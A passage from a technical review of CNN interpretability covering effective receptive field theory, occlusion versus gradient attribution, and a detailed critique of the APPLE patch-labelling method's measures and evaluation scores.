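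These results concern whole feature vectors, which in conv4 of AlexNet contain 384 values. Many units with wide fields could together determine a position precisely even if none could alone. The experiments therefore show that deep layers retain fine information about position, but they are only indirect evidence that a single unit uses a small region.

### Why the edges count for little

In 2016, Luo and colleagues explained mathematically why a unit should use only part of its receptive field. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the unit's value with respect to that pixel, so the effective receptive field is the distribution of this gradient over the pixels.

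The simplest case is a stack of *n* convolutional layers with stride 1, one channel each, no biases or ReLUs, and all weights equal to 1. A pixel's gradient is then the number of paths through the layers from the pixel to the unit. Rows and columns behave alike and independently, so one can count paths along a single row. With kernels three places wide, the counts are:

```
1 layer                1    1    1
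2 layers          1    2    3    2    1
3 layers     1    3    6    7    6    3    1
```

Each number is the sum of the three nearest numbers in the line above. The centre pixel has the most paths, while the outermost pixel on each side always has just one.

Now follow a path back from the unit to the pixels. At each layer, it moves one place left, stays where it is, or moves one place right. If one picks a path at random, the three moves are equally likely, so the path's final position is the sum of *n* independent random steps of −1, 0 or 1. One step has a mean of 0 and a variance of

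$$\frac{(-1)^2+0^2+1^2}{3}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation after *n* layers is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{3}}$$

For a kernel *k* places wide, the same reasoning gives

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

By the central limit theorem, the distribution approaches a Gaussian (bell curve) as *n* grows. The theoretical width is 2*n* + 1 for kernels of width 3.

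With 10 layers, the standard deviation is √(20/3) ≈ 2.6 pixels and the theoretical width is 21. The centre pixel has 8,953 paths to the unit, and the middle 11 pixels of the row have 97% of the total influence. With 40 layers, the standard deviation is √(80/3) ≈ 5.2 pixels, the theoretical width is 81, and the middle 21 pixels have about 96% of the influence. Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field almost four times as wide but only doubles the standard deviation. The effective field shrinks relative to the theoretical field in proportion to 1/√*n*, which Luo and colleagues found surprising.

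### Weights, strides and training

Real networks have unequal weights. If the weights are positive, the steps have unequal probabilities. For example, weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ give each step a variance of ½, which reduces the standard deviation after 10 layers to 2.2 pixels. Putting all the weight on the two ends raises it to 3.2 pixels, which is still small compared with the 21-pixel field. Luo and colleagues started training with larger weights towards the edges of the kernels. This sped up training by 30% in a few cases, but not consistently.

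Networks usually start with random weights, some of them negative, so positive and negative gradients average out to zero. Luo and colleagues therefore tracked the variance of the gradient and showed that it spreads in the same way as the path counts. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of this variance, so its Gaussian is √2 times as wide as the variance's. They had no proof for trained networks, whose negative weights are not random, but found that the theory still worked reasonably well.

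A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. If this blocking is independent of the weights and of the gradient arriving from the layer above, it changes the strength of the gradient distribution but not its shape. In experiments with random networks, ReLUs made the distribution slightly less Gaussian, partly because the gradient now depended on the input image. On logarithmic axes, the effective field's size grew with the number of layers at a slope of 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5. The ratio of its size to that of the theoretical field had a slope of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

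Strides above 1 enlarge the effective field as well as the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues replaced three of 15 ordinary convolutions with stride-2 convolutions, and the effective field grew considerably. Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the positions a kernel covers, had a similar effect. Skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output, make the effective field smaller because, in terms of random steps, the part of the signal that takes the shortcut does not move.

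The step argument also gives rough sizes for networks with strides. If neighbouring fields lie *j* pixels apart, a step of one place covers *j* pixels, so a layer adds *j*²(*k*² − 1)/12 to the variance. If the weights are equal and max pooling is treated as averaging, the standard deviation in AlexNet is 13.8 pixels for pool2, 19.0 for conv3, 23.1 for conv4 and 29.6 for pool5. The widths Zhou and colleagues measured are between 2.4 and 2.7 times these values in all four layers. This is a good match for a calculation that ignores the trained weights, and it supports the idea that architecture largely determines the average size.

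For conv5_3 in VGG-16, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 26.5 pixels. A square extending two standard deviations either side of the centre would be 106 pixels wide, compared with 196 for the theoretical field. That square would cover over a fifth of the area of a 224×224 image, so even a correctly sized patch would be large in this layer.

Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network with skip connections throughout, to label every part of street scenes from the CamVid dataset. The network's top layer had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, or about 30% of the theoretical width. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images. This network's theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Its effective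 field grew a lot during training but still did not fill the image.

### Where occlusion and gradients disagree

Occlusion measures how much a neuron's value changes when a block of pixels is replaced, whereas the gradient gives the value's rate of change for tiny adjustments to the image. In a purely linear network, one could calculate the effect of any occluder from the gradient, but this does not hold for networks with ReLUs and max pooling.

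In the pooling window with the values 0, 0, 7 and 13, the gradient assigns all the influence to the 13 and none to the 7. If an occluder reduces the 13 to 0, the 7 takes its place and the pooled value falls by only 6. A gradient can therefore overstate the importance of a region when another region provides similar evidence. It can also miss a region that suppresses the neuron. If the neuron's value before the ReLU is −5, the gradient is zero for every pixel, but covering that region could make the neuron active.

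Occlusion has its own problems, because an occluder adds new content to the image as well as hiding what was there. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, points out that a patch of random noise may hardly affect a neuron that responds to fine texture, since noise is finely textured. Noise can also lower the value of a neuron that responds to blank areas, even though the occluder covered nothing of interest.

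Fu compared occlusion with guided backpropagation in channels of trained networks. For each channel, he averaged maps over the 100 image patches that raised its value most and the 100 that lowered it most. His occluders were a tenth as wide as the theoretical receptive field. His occlusion maps recorded the size of a change but not its direction, so they were almost identical to the sum of the guided backpropagation maps for the raising and lowering patches.

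This agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Fu measured it by correlation, and he warns that the many near-zero pixels around the edges of such maps raise correlations. He also compared averages over many images, so differences on individual images can cancel out. Most of his maps for conv3 to conv5 of AlexNet were roughly Gaussian and centred in the field, so two methods could agree on them without revealing much about any particular channel. Earlier layers had more distinctive maps, such as that of a conv2 channel that responded to bright spots on the left of its field but was suppressed by objects in the middle.

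The measured region also depends on the images used. Fu mapped receptive fields with simple bars, as neurophysiologists do with animals. In the deeper layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the bar maps overlapped less and less with the maps from natural images. In AlexNet, even the best black or white bar produced less than half the response of a channel's top ten image patches.

To show the evidence behind one activation in one photograph, a researcher needs the map for that photograph rather than the average. Zhou and colleagues' method produces such a map before the averaging step. This takes about 5,000 forward passes, but the same passes produce maps for every neuron in the network. The gradient takes one backward pass per neuron, so tracing only a few neurons this way takes much less computation.

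### Later measurements

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured nine trained networks from the ResNet family. They averaged the last feature maps over all channels, computed the gradient of the central position, discarded negative values and averaged the results over a set of bird photographs. They then fitted a Gaussian to the result. The table shows the five standard ResNets.

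| Network | Theoretical width (pixels) | Standard deviation, horizontal and vertical (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 76.5 and 73.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.1 and 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8 and 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1 and 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60.6 and 58.7 |

The theoretical width for ResNet-50 differs from the 483 pixels that Araujo and colleagues list because the two versions of the network differ in detail. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the theoretical width more than triples, but the effective field does not grow. Kim and colleagues note that this contradicts the √*n* growth that Luo and colleagues reported. Skip connections may explain part of the difference. Image size probably matters too, since two standard deviations to either side of the centre span about 240 pixels, which is wider than the 224-pixel images.

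Kim and colleagues also question the conjecture by Araujo and colleagues that good recognition needs a large theoretical field. Wide-ResNet-50-2 has a theoretical field of 427 pixels and an accuracy of 78.5%, while ResNet-152 has a field of 1,451 pixels and an accuracy of 78.3%. This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't keep rising with field size, but little evidence against a minimum size, because all nine networks had fields far wider than the image.

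The Gaussian shape is only approximate. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern inside it, in which neighbouring pixels had very different influence. They traced the pattern to kernels of odd width with a stride of 2. When a kernel three places wide moves two places at a time, every second place falls into two windows and the others into only one. These differences accumulate over several layers. The pattern is too fine to change the outline drawn around a patch, but it makes individual pixels in a gradient map harder to interpret.

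Work outside image classification also supports distinguishing the region a network could use from the region it does use. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) examines networks that predict a function from some of its values. One of them, SConvCNP, can in principle use the whole input, but its effective field stayed local after training. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) studies networks that simulate changes in materials, and attributes the shape of the effective field to correlations in the training data. This explanation would fit Luo and colleagues' observation that the effective field grew during training.

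Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, measured how the effective field grows inside a trained ResNet-50, which has four stages. For each of the 5,000 validation images in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they computed the standard deviation of the gradient for the central position at the end of every stage. This standard deviation grew by an average factor of 2.29 per stage. They compare this with the spacing between neighbouring fields, which doubles from each stage to the next.

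In the version of ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues measured, the theoretical widths at the ends of the four stages are 35, 91, 267 and 427 pixels, so they grow by an average factor of 2.38 per stage. The effective field therefore grows almost as fast as the theoretical one when much of the growth comes from strides. The relative shrinkage that Luo and colleagues derived applies to consecutive layers with the same spacing. AlexNet has such layers from conv3 to pool5, where the measured share in Places-CNN falls from 53% to 37%.

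## APPLE: ranking neurons and extracting their patches, 2017–2018

Zeiler and Fergus chose channels at random and studied the projections by eye, which is impractical for a network with thousands of channels. APPLE (Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation) automates most of this work. It ranks the hidden neurons, uses a deconvnet to trace the highest-ranked ones back to patches of the image, and labels what each patch contains.

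Konam (2017) developed the first version of APPLE, alongside software for small drones, in a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Vision-Based Navigation and Deep-Learning Explanation for Autonomy*. One intended use was a drone that flies forward unless its network detects a person. If the drone stops, its user should be able to find out whether the network responded to a person or to something else in the scene.

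The thesis dates from May 2017. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam et al., 2017) added two more ways to rank neurons. It was presented that year at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah et al., 2017) then tested the method on many more images. It has a 2017 copyright notice but came out in February 2018.

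### From the image to labelled patches

1. Run the image forward through the network to get its class. APPLE continues only if it has a patch classifier for that class.
2. In each chosen layer, compute an importance measure for every neuron and rank the neurons by it.
3. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
4. Project each of them back to the pixels with a deconvnet.
5. Cut out the patch of the image that the projection leads to.
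6. Give the patch to a separately trained classifier, which rates how likely each label is, such as "nose" or "paw".
7. Sort the patches by the classifier's confidence and show them to the user with their labels.

Both Konam's thesis and the 2018 paper use VGG-16. The thesis covers layers 3 to 9, which gives 35 patches per image, and the 2018 paper covers layers 5 to 7, which gives 15. The researchers left out the other layers because patches from earlier layers are too small to label and patches from later layers include most of the image. They number only the convolutions, so layers 5 to 7 are conv3_1, conv3_2 and conv3_3, with theoretical receptive fields 24, 32 and 40 pixels wide.

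Because of step 7, the user first sees the patches that the patch classifier labels most confidently, whatever the rank of their neurons. In one of Konam's examples, these patches all show a polar bear's nose. Konam considers this sensible because the nose has a distinctive colour against the white bear and the snow. But that colour would make the nose easy for the patch classifier to label whether or not VGG-16 relied on the nose.

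### Four measures of importance

Konam reasoned that a neuron can matter because it has high values or because the next layer multiplies them by large weights. High variance might also indicate importance, because it could mean that the neuron detects changes in intensity, such as those at the edges of objects. This reasoning gives four measures of a neuron's importance.

Let the values in a neuron's activation matrix be *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, with mean *ā*. The two activation measures are

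$$\text{activation sum}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i$$

$$\text{activation variance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar{a})^2$$

The weight sum and weight variance use the same formulas, but with the weights that the next layer applies to the neuron's output.

Suppose a layer has three channels, each with a 2×2 feature map and four outgoing weights. Channel A has the feature map from the earlier ReLU example.

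| Channel | Activations | Sum | Variance | Outgoing weights | Sum | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 0, 7, 13 | 20 | 29.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 1.25 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 0 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 16 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 |

For channel A, the mean activation is 5, so the variance is (25 + 25 + 4 + 64)/4 = 29.5.

The activation sum ranks B first, although B responds equally everywhere and so doesn't indicate where the object is. The activation variance ranks A first. The weight variance ranks B first, but B's weight sum is 0 because its positive and negative weights cancel. A channel that strongly suppresses the next layer would rank even lower by weight sum, since its weights are negative.

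The weight sum ranks C first, even though C is inactive and contributes nothing to this classification. Konam noticed this problem and considered only neurons with an activation above zero when ranking by weights. Excluding C leaves A with the highest weight sum.

None of the four measures uses the class scores. The activation measures would rank the neurons the same way whether the question was why the network answered "polar bear" or why it didn't answer "dog". The weight measures also don't depend on the image, except that inactive neurons are excluded. They can identify neurons that have a large effect on the next layer in general, but not neurons that matter to a particular class.

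### Problems in the printed formulas

Konam and colleagues changed the test for inactive neurons in the 2018 paper. They multiply the weight measures by 1 if the activation is at least 0, and by 0 otherwise. They apply this test after the activation function, and a ReLU's output is never negative, so the test excludes nothing and C would again come first. "At least 0" may be a misprint for "greater than 0", but even then the formula would not discard C. It would give C a score of 0, which is higher than the score of any active neuron with a negative weight sum.

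Konam's thesis computes the activation measures from the values before the ReLU, while the 2018 paper uses the values after it. Before the ReLU, channel A's values were −11, −5, 7 and 13, which have a sum of 4 and a variance of 90. The choice could change the ranking a lot, because a channel that responds to one small part of the image may have large negative values everywhere else.

The weight formulas are also incomplete. A channel in conv3_1 feeds all 256 filters of conv3_2 through one 3×3 slice per filter, so it has 2,304 outgoing weights. The printed sums run over the rows and columns of a single slice, and the formulas include no rule for choosing a slice or combining all 256.

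### Unit or channel

It is also unclear what a "neuron" is in APPLE. In the thesis, each neuron has an index (*x*, *y*), which looks like a grid position, but it passes on a whole matrix of values, as a channel does. In the 2018 paper, Konam and colleagues write the activation sum as

$$\sum_{\hat{m},\hat{n}}A_{c,\,j+\hat{m},\,k+\hat{n}}$$

where *c* is the channel, *j* and *k* are the row and column, and the sum runs over a window the size of the kernel around that position. This formula scores a unit together with its neighbours. But they also introduce a neuron by its row and column alone, which could mean all the channels at one grid position.

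Layer conv3_3 has 256 channels, each with 3,136 grid positions, for a total of 802,816 units. The top five neurons would therefore be about 2% of the candidates if each channel counts as a neuron, or 0.0006% if each unit does.

If a neuron is a channel, APPLE also needs a rule for choosing a position within it. Each patch probably came from one position, since the patches are supposed to be small enough to show a single body part. Neither the thesis nor the 2018 paper gives a rule, though the position of the strongest activation would be an obvious choice.

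If "neuron" means a single unit, the patches for the top five neurons may be slightly shifted copies of one picture. With a 3×3 window, the sums for two adjacent units share six of their nine values, so high scores tend to occur next to each other. In conv3_3, the receptive fields of adjacent units are 40 pixels wide and offset by only 4 pixels.

The weight measures also can't distinguish between units in the same channel, because those units share the same outgoing weights, which contain no information about position in the image. In conv3_3, 3,136 units would therefore tie for first place.

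### Ranking with altered copies

Lengerich and colleagues instead altered the test image to make a set of slightly different copies, and used the whole set to compute two measures for each neuron.

Their first measure is activation–output correlation. If a neuron has the activation *a*ᵢ on copy *i* and the network has the output *y*ᵢ, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar{a})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar{a})^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

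They rank neurons by the magnitude of *r*, so a neuron whose activation rises as the output falls can also rank highly.

The second measure is activation precision. In statistics, precision is 1 divided by the variance, so neurons whose activation varies little from copy to copy score higher.

Here is a small example with four copies:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation | Precision |
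| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | | |
| Neuron P | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neuron Q | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

P's activation rises linearly with the output, so its correlation is 1. Its variance is 5, so its precision is 1/5 = 0.2. Q has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4, but its activation is unrelated to the output. Ranking by correlation therefore puts P first, while ranking by precision puts Q first.

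Lengerich and colleagues conclude that correlation selects neurons that strongly influence the output, while precision selects neurons that respond to generalisable features. They suggest comparing the two sets to study what the network attends to.

Correlation improves on the four earlier measures by taking the output into account, but it doesn't establish that a neuron influences the output. Suppose the alterations blur a bear's face in some copies of the image. The class score drops, and so does the activation of every neuron that responds to faces, including any that the later layers don't use. Finding out which of these neurons affect the score requires changing the neurons themselves, as later methods do.

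When there are many more candidates than copies, a unit can also rank highly by chance. If there were 50 copies and the neurons varied independently, with no relation to the output, most correlations would lie within about 0.15 of zero, but the largest of 256 would be around 0.4 and the largest of 802,816 around 0.6.

Precision depends on a neuron's scale. If Q's activations were ten times smaller, its precision would rise from 4 to 400, even though it would still respond to the same things. A neuron that stays at zero on every copy has infinite precision, so the measure makes sense only if one first excludes inactive neurons.

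### Whether the patches show the object

Konam's thesis and the 2018 paper both report an object localisation score, the share of selected patches that contain at least some pixels of the object. The researchers compared the patches with the original images by hand.

Konam tested the four original measures on 10 photographs of polar bears. The photographs came from an internet search, because ImageNet has few polar bears and VGG-16 had probably been trained on them. Their backgrounds included snow, rocks and water. There were 35 patches per photograph, so 350 for each measure. In 8 of the 40 combinations of photograph and measure, every patch contained part of the bear.

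Konam and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They collected 360 images from the internet, 120 each of polar bears, Great Pyrenees dogs and people, in varied poses, lighting and surroundings. For the animals they used VGG-16 with its ImageNet weights, and for the people they trained the same architecture on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrians. Taking 15 patches per image gave 5,400 patches to score for each measure. They also added a baseline of 15 randomly chosen neurons per image, which the thesis lacks.

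| Measure | Thesis, 10 images | 2018 paper, 360 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight sum | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Weight variance | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Activation sum | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Activation variance | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Random neurons | not tested | 0.54 |

The differences between the four measures are probably noise. In the thesis, the gap between 0.94 and 0.91 amounts to about ten patches. The weight sum ranked first in the thesis but tied for last among the four in the larger experiment. Konam and colleagues report the same results for all three kinds of object, but they publish only the averages.

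APPLE's selection finds patches on the object much more often than a random selection does. The gap between 0.54 and 0.91 is far too large to be noise, even if the patches from each image overlap heavily. Konam and colleagues also take the location of the patches as a sign that they contribute highly to the classification, but that doesn't follow. A bear against snow has more edges and contrast than its background, so a method that simply selected strong activations would also pick patches on the bear, whether or not the later layers used those activations to recognise it.

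The high scores of the weight measures are the hardest to explain. Weights don't distinguish a position on the bear from one in the snow, so something else must have determined the positions. The paper describes the baseline only as a random choice of neurons, so it's unclear how the random patches were placed. If APPLE placed each channel's patch at its strongest activation but placed the random patches anywhere, the gap between the weight measures and the baseline may come entirely from the placement rather than the ranking. If it placed both in the same way, channels with large outgoing weights must respond to objects unusually often. A useful control would be to choose channels at random and place their patches at the strongest activation.

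It would also help to know how the baseline treated inactive neurons, because a deconvnet that starts from zero activation produces an empty image, which has no patch to score.

The most direct test of importance would be to cover the selected patches and measure how much the class score falls. Konam and colleagues propose this test in their conclusion, and Konam had already suggested measuring the drop in accuracy on altered images, but neither the thesis nor the 2018 paper includes such a test. The results therefore support the claim that the selected patches tend to lie on the object, but not that the selected neurons matter most to the classification.

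### Labelling the patches

The patch classifier labels patches so that people don't have to interpret them. For polar bears and dogs, it chooses between eyes, ears, nose, fur, paws and "none", which covers the background and parts of the animal that are hard to identify. For people, the labels are head, torso, hand, leg, foot and "none".

Konam and colleagues cropped about 80 training examples per label by hand, or 480 for each kind of object, each 128 × 128 pixels. Konam had used about 120 per label in an earlier demonstration with people. The classifier combines two standard techniques. A support vector machine finds a boundary that separates examples with different labels, and AdaBoost trains several of these in turn, giving more weight to the examples that the previous ones got wrong. The support vector machines measure the similarity of two examples *x* and *x*′ as

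$$K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$$

with γ = 0.096. A second setting, *c* = 0.771, controls how heavily training penalises mistakes. Konam chose both settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

The classifier correctly labeled 80% of the crops held back from training, but it did worse on the patches that APPLE selected. In the table, top-1 precision is the share of patches whose most likely label was correct, and top-2 precision is the share whose correct label was among the two most likely. The researchers decided the correct labels by hand.

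| Measure | Top-1, thesis | Top-1, 2018 paper | Top-2, 2018 paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight sum | 0.571 | 0.610 | 0.810 |
| Weight variance | 0.551 | 0.632 | 0.784 |
| Activation sum | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.832 |
| Activation variance | 0.608 | 0.641 | 0.871 |
| Random neurons | not tested | 0.614 | 0.782 |

Konam and colleagues blame the small training set and low-resolution images, which led the classifier to confuse eyes with noses and fur with background. Patch size may be another reason. A patch from a single unit in layers 5 to 7 is at most 40 pixels wide, so it would have to be enlarged at least threefold to match the training crops. A person cropping an ear by hand also includes the whole ear, while a patch from the network may contain only the ear's edge.

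The labels are much more accurate than uniform guessing among six labels, which would be right 17% of the time. But a classifier that always answered "fur" might also do fairly well, because fur covers most of a polar bear. The published results don't show how often each label was correct.

Random neurons scored about as well on label precision as the selected ones, and slightly better than those with the highest weight sums. Konam and colleagues find this unsurprising because "none" is one of the labels. A patch of bare snow counts as a success if the classifier labels it "none". Label precision therefore measures how well the patch classifier works and can't be used to tell whether APPLE chose the right neurons.

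The random result is also hard to reconcile with the thesis, in which Konam reports that the classifier was right on less than 10% of the patches whose correct label was "none". In the 2018 experiment, 46% of the random patches contained no part of the object. If the classifier had labelled 10% of these correctly and every other patch correctly, its precision would have been 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.586, which is below the reported 0.614. The classifier must have become much better at recognising background, at least for some of the images. Yet both texts give the same settings, number of crops per label and 80% test accuracy.

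The fixed list of labels also limits what a user can learn. If VGG-16 recognised polar bears partly by the snow, the patch classifier could only label a patch of snow as "none" or mislabel it as a part of the bear. The user would have to look at the patch to discover the snow, which is the manual work the labels were meant to replace.

Each class needs its own patch classifier, so covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes at 480 crops per class would take 480,000 crops. Konam and colleagues suggest finding the labels through web searches and paying online workers to make the crops.

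### Comparison with class activation maps

Konam and colleagues also compared APPLE with class activation mapping (CAM), a method from 2015 that highlights the parts of an image that support a particular class. CAM needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps and computes the class scores directly from those averages. If *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the value of channel *k* at one position and *w*ₖ is the weight that connects the channel to the class, the map is

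$$M(x,y)=\sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

CAM then enlarges the map to the size of the image. Unlike APPLE's four original measures, CAM uses the weights for a specific class. VGG-16 has fully connected layers instead of the averaging step that CAM needs, so using CAM means modifying and retraining the network. APPLE works on the unmodified network, which Konam and colleagues consider a major advantage.

In the thesis, Konam compared the patches with CAM by eye, drawing those chosen by weight sum on the photographs, and found that patches from layers 3 to 7 covered roughly the same areas as CAM. Konam chose not to measure the overlap because the patches contain some background, and a numerical score would make APPLE look worse than it was. But including background is a shortcoming in a method that is supposed to locate evidence, so a score that penalised it would have been informative.

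In the 2018 paper, Konam and colleagues used the activation sum and layers 5 to 7. They report that the patches together cover the entire object, and always more of it than CAM highlights. If the patches come from single units, they could not cover an animal that takes up half the image. Five patches each of 24, 32 and 40 pixels a side cover at most 16,000 pixels, or 32% of a 224 × 224 image.

Covering more of the object also doesn't show that an explanation is better. CAM is meant to show the parts that distinguish one class from others, which may be only the face. A box around the whole photograph would cover more of the object than either method does, but it would reveal nothing about what the network used.

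## How layer depth and image resolution affect the match with the object

APPLE's choice of layers (3 to 9 at first, 5 to 7 in 2018) affects how often a patch matches the object. A very wide patch from a deep layer will include part of the object almost wherever the patch is.

### Why APPLE leaves out most layers

Konam left out layers 1 and 2 because their patches are small and because earlier research had shown that the first layers of such networks mostly detect strokes and edges. He left out layers 10 to 13 because a patch that covers most of the image contains too many parts of the animal for a single label. Konam and colleagues gave the same reasons for the narrower range, so by 2018 they apparently considered the patches from layers 3 and 4 too small and those from layers 8 and 9 too large.

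The narrower range probably came from looking at the patches. When Konam drew them on photographs of polar bears, those from layers 5 to 7 captured the bear with little background, while those from layers 8 and 9 covered large parts of the image. Lengerich and colleagues saw the same in photographs of people. Neither text includes a measurement of how much background the patches contained.

The arithmetic only partly supports these reasons. The table is for a unit whose field lies in the middle of the image, and it leaves out any part of the field past the image's edge. The third column is for the 224 × 224 pixel images that VGG-16 normally uses, and the fourth is for 68 × 128 pixel images, the size Konam used to train his network for detecting people. The last column shows how much of a 100 × 100 pixel object the field could cover.

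| Layer | Field (pixels a side) | Share of 224 × 224 image | Share of 68 × 128 image | Share of 100 × 100 object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24 | 1.1% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 32 | 2.0% | 12% | 10% |
| 7 | 40 | 3.2% | 18% | 16% |
| 8 | 60 | 7.2% | 41% | 36% |
| 9 | 76 | 12% | 59% | 58% |
| 10 | 92 | 17% | 72% | 85% |
| 11 | 132 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 164 | 54% | 100% | 100% |

Konam's description is accurate for the small images of people, where a layer 10 field is wider than the image and covers 72% of its area. It is inaccurate for the polar bears, because a layer 10 field covers only 17% of a 224 × 224 image, and no field before layer 12 covers more than half of it. Since measured fields are usually smaller than theoretical ones, the real gap is probably larger.

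One possible explanation is that APPLE projected whole channels rather than single units. Konam's thesis does treat a neuron as a whole matrix of activations. Suppose a channel is active at positions spread over 96 pixels in each direction, roughly the size of a 100-pixel bear. If the deconvnet starts from all of these positions, the rectangle around the result can be 96 pixels wider and taller than a single unit's field. Its sides would then be up to 156 pixels long in layer 8, 172 in layer 9 and 188 in layer 10, covering up to 49%, 59% and 70% of the image. These figures fit what Konam saw.

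Other results are more consistent with patches from single units than from whole channels. Many of the published patches are close-ups of a nose, whereas a rectangle from a whole channel in layer 7 would be 136 pixels wide in this example and would show the entire bear. Patches that large would also touch the object nearly every time, even for randomly chosen neurons, but randomly chosen neurons scored only 0.54 in the 2018 experiment. The versions of APPLE may have differed on this point, or Konam may have generalised from layers 12 and 13 to all the layers after the ninth.

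Even so, Konam was probably right to leave out layer 10. A patch is hard to label when it is large relative to the object, and a 92-pixel patch can contain 85% of a 100-pixel bear. Such a patch might show the eyes, ears, nose and fur together, although most of the photograph lies outside it.

### The chance of touching the object

Neurons in deeper layers trace back to wider patches, which are more likely to contain some pixels of the object. The object localisation score should therefore rise with depth even if the neurons have nothing to do with the object. None of the APPLE texts calculates how large this effect is.

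Take a 100 × 100 object in the middle of a 224 × 224 image, so that it occupies columns 62 to 161, counting from 0. Now place a layer 7 patch, which is 40 pixels wide, at random inside the image. Its left edge can be in any of 224 − 40 + 1 = 185 columns. The patch shares at least one column with the object if its left edge is anywhere from column 23 to column 161, which is 139 of the 185 possibilities. The same holds for the rows, and the two are independent, so the chance of touching the object is

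$$\left(\frac{139}{185}\right)^2 = 0.56$$

For a patch *w* pixels wide, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{touch})=\left(\frac{w+99}{225-w}\right)^2$$

until *w* reaches 63, after which a patch inside the image can't miss the object. The next table also shows the average share of a random patch's area that lies on the object.

| Layer | Patch width | Chance of touching the object | Average share of the patch on the object |
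| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 76 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

In layers 8 and 9, a score near 1 is therefore almost no evidence about the neurons. These two layers supplied 10 of the 35 patches per photograph in Konam's thesis. If all 10 touched the bear, an overall score of 0.91 would mean that about 87% of the other 25 did too. Only 39% of random patches from layers 3 to 7 would be expected to touch it, so for an object of this size, chance hits in the deep layers could not explain the thesis's results.

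The expected score also depends heavily on the object's size. Averaged over layers 5 to 7, random patches would touch the 100-pixel object 47% of the time, a 110-pixel object 54% of the time and a 150-pixel object 87% of the time. Konam and colleagues also reported a score of 54% for random neurons, which is consistent with the suspicion that they placed the random patches anywhere in the image. The match isn't strong evidence, because their photographs contained objects of many sizes and shapes.

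In small images, the score can be almost meaningless. If an upright person fills the middle 34 columns and 96 rows of a 68 × 128 image, every patch from layers 5 to 9 touches the person, wherever the patch lies. Random patches from layers 3 to 9 would score 0.92 on average.

Lengerich and colleagues, who also looked for people, reported scores between 0.91 and 0.96 for the top five neurons per layer. For the top 20, the scores fell to between 0.79 and 0.91, below the 0.92 in this example. They don't give the size of their test images, but the lower scores mean that the images were probably larger or the people in them smaller. Without scores for random patches from the same images, one can't tell how much of the score comes from the choice of neurons.

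Their results are also less independent of Konam's than they look. They averaged over five images and Konam used ten photographs of polar bears, yet the scores for the four original measures are identical to two decimal places. Neither text explains why.

Lengerich and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on the patches that each measure selected, and recorded its accuracy. Accuracy differed much more between the measures than localisation did. Patches chosen by weight sum had a localisation score of 0.94 but gave an accuracy of only 0.607, the lowest of the six measures. Patches chosen by activation precision had a localisation score of 0.96 and gave an accuracy of 0.94. Evidently, patches that touched the person were not always useful for recognising a person. The exact order of the measures is uncertain because there were so few test images.

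### Stricter scores

Three measures of how well a patch matches an object are the share of the patch that lies on the object, the share of the object that the patch covers, and intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area). The table applies all three to the 100-pixel object. Every patch in the table counts as correct under the object localisation score.

| Patch | Share of patch on object | Share of object covered | Intersection over union |
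| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 7, wholly on the object | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Layer 9, in the corner of the image | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Layer 9, centred on the object | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Layer 13, centred on the object | 26% | 100% | 26% |

The corner patch from layer 9 contains a 14 × 14 piece of the object, and the other 96.6% of its area is background. Counting this patch as a success overstates how much the network focuses on the object.

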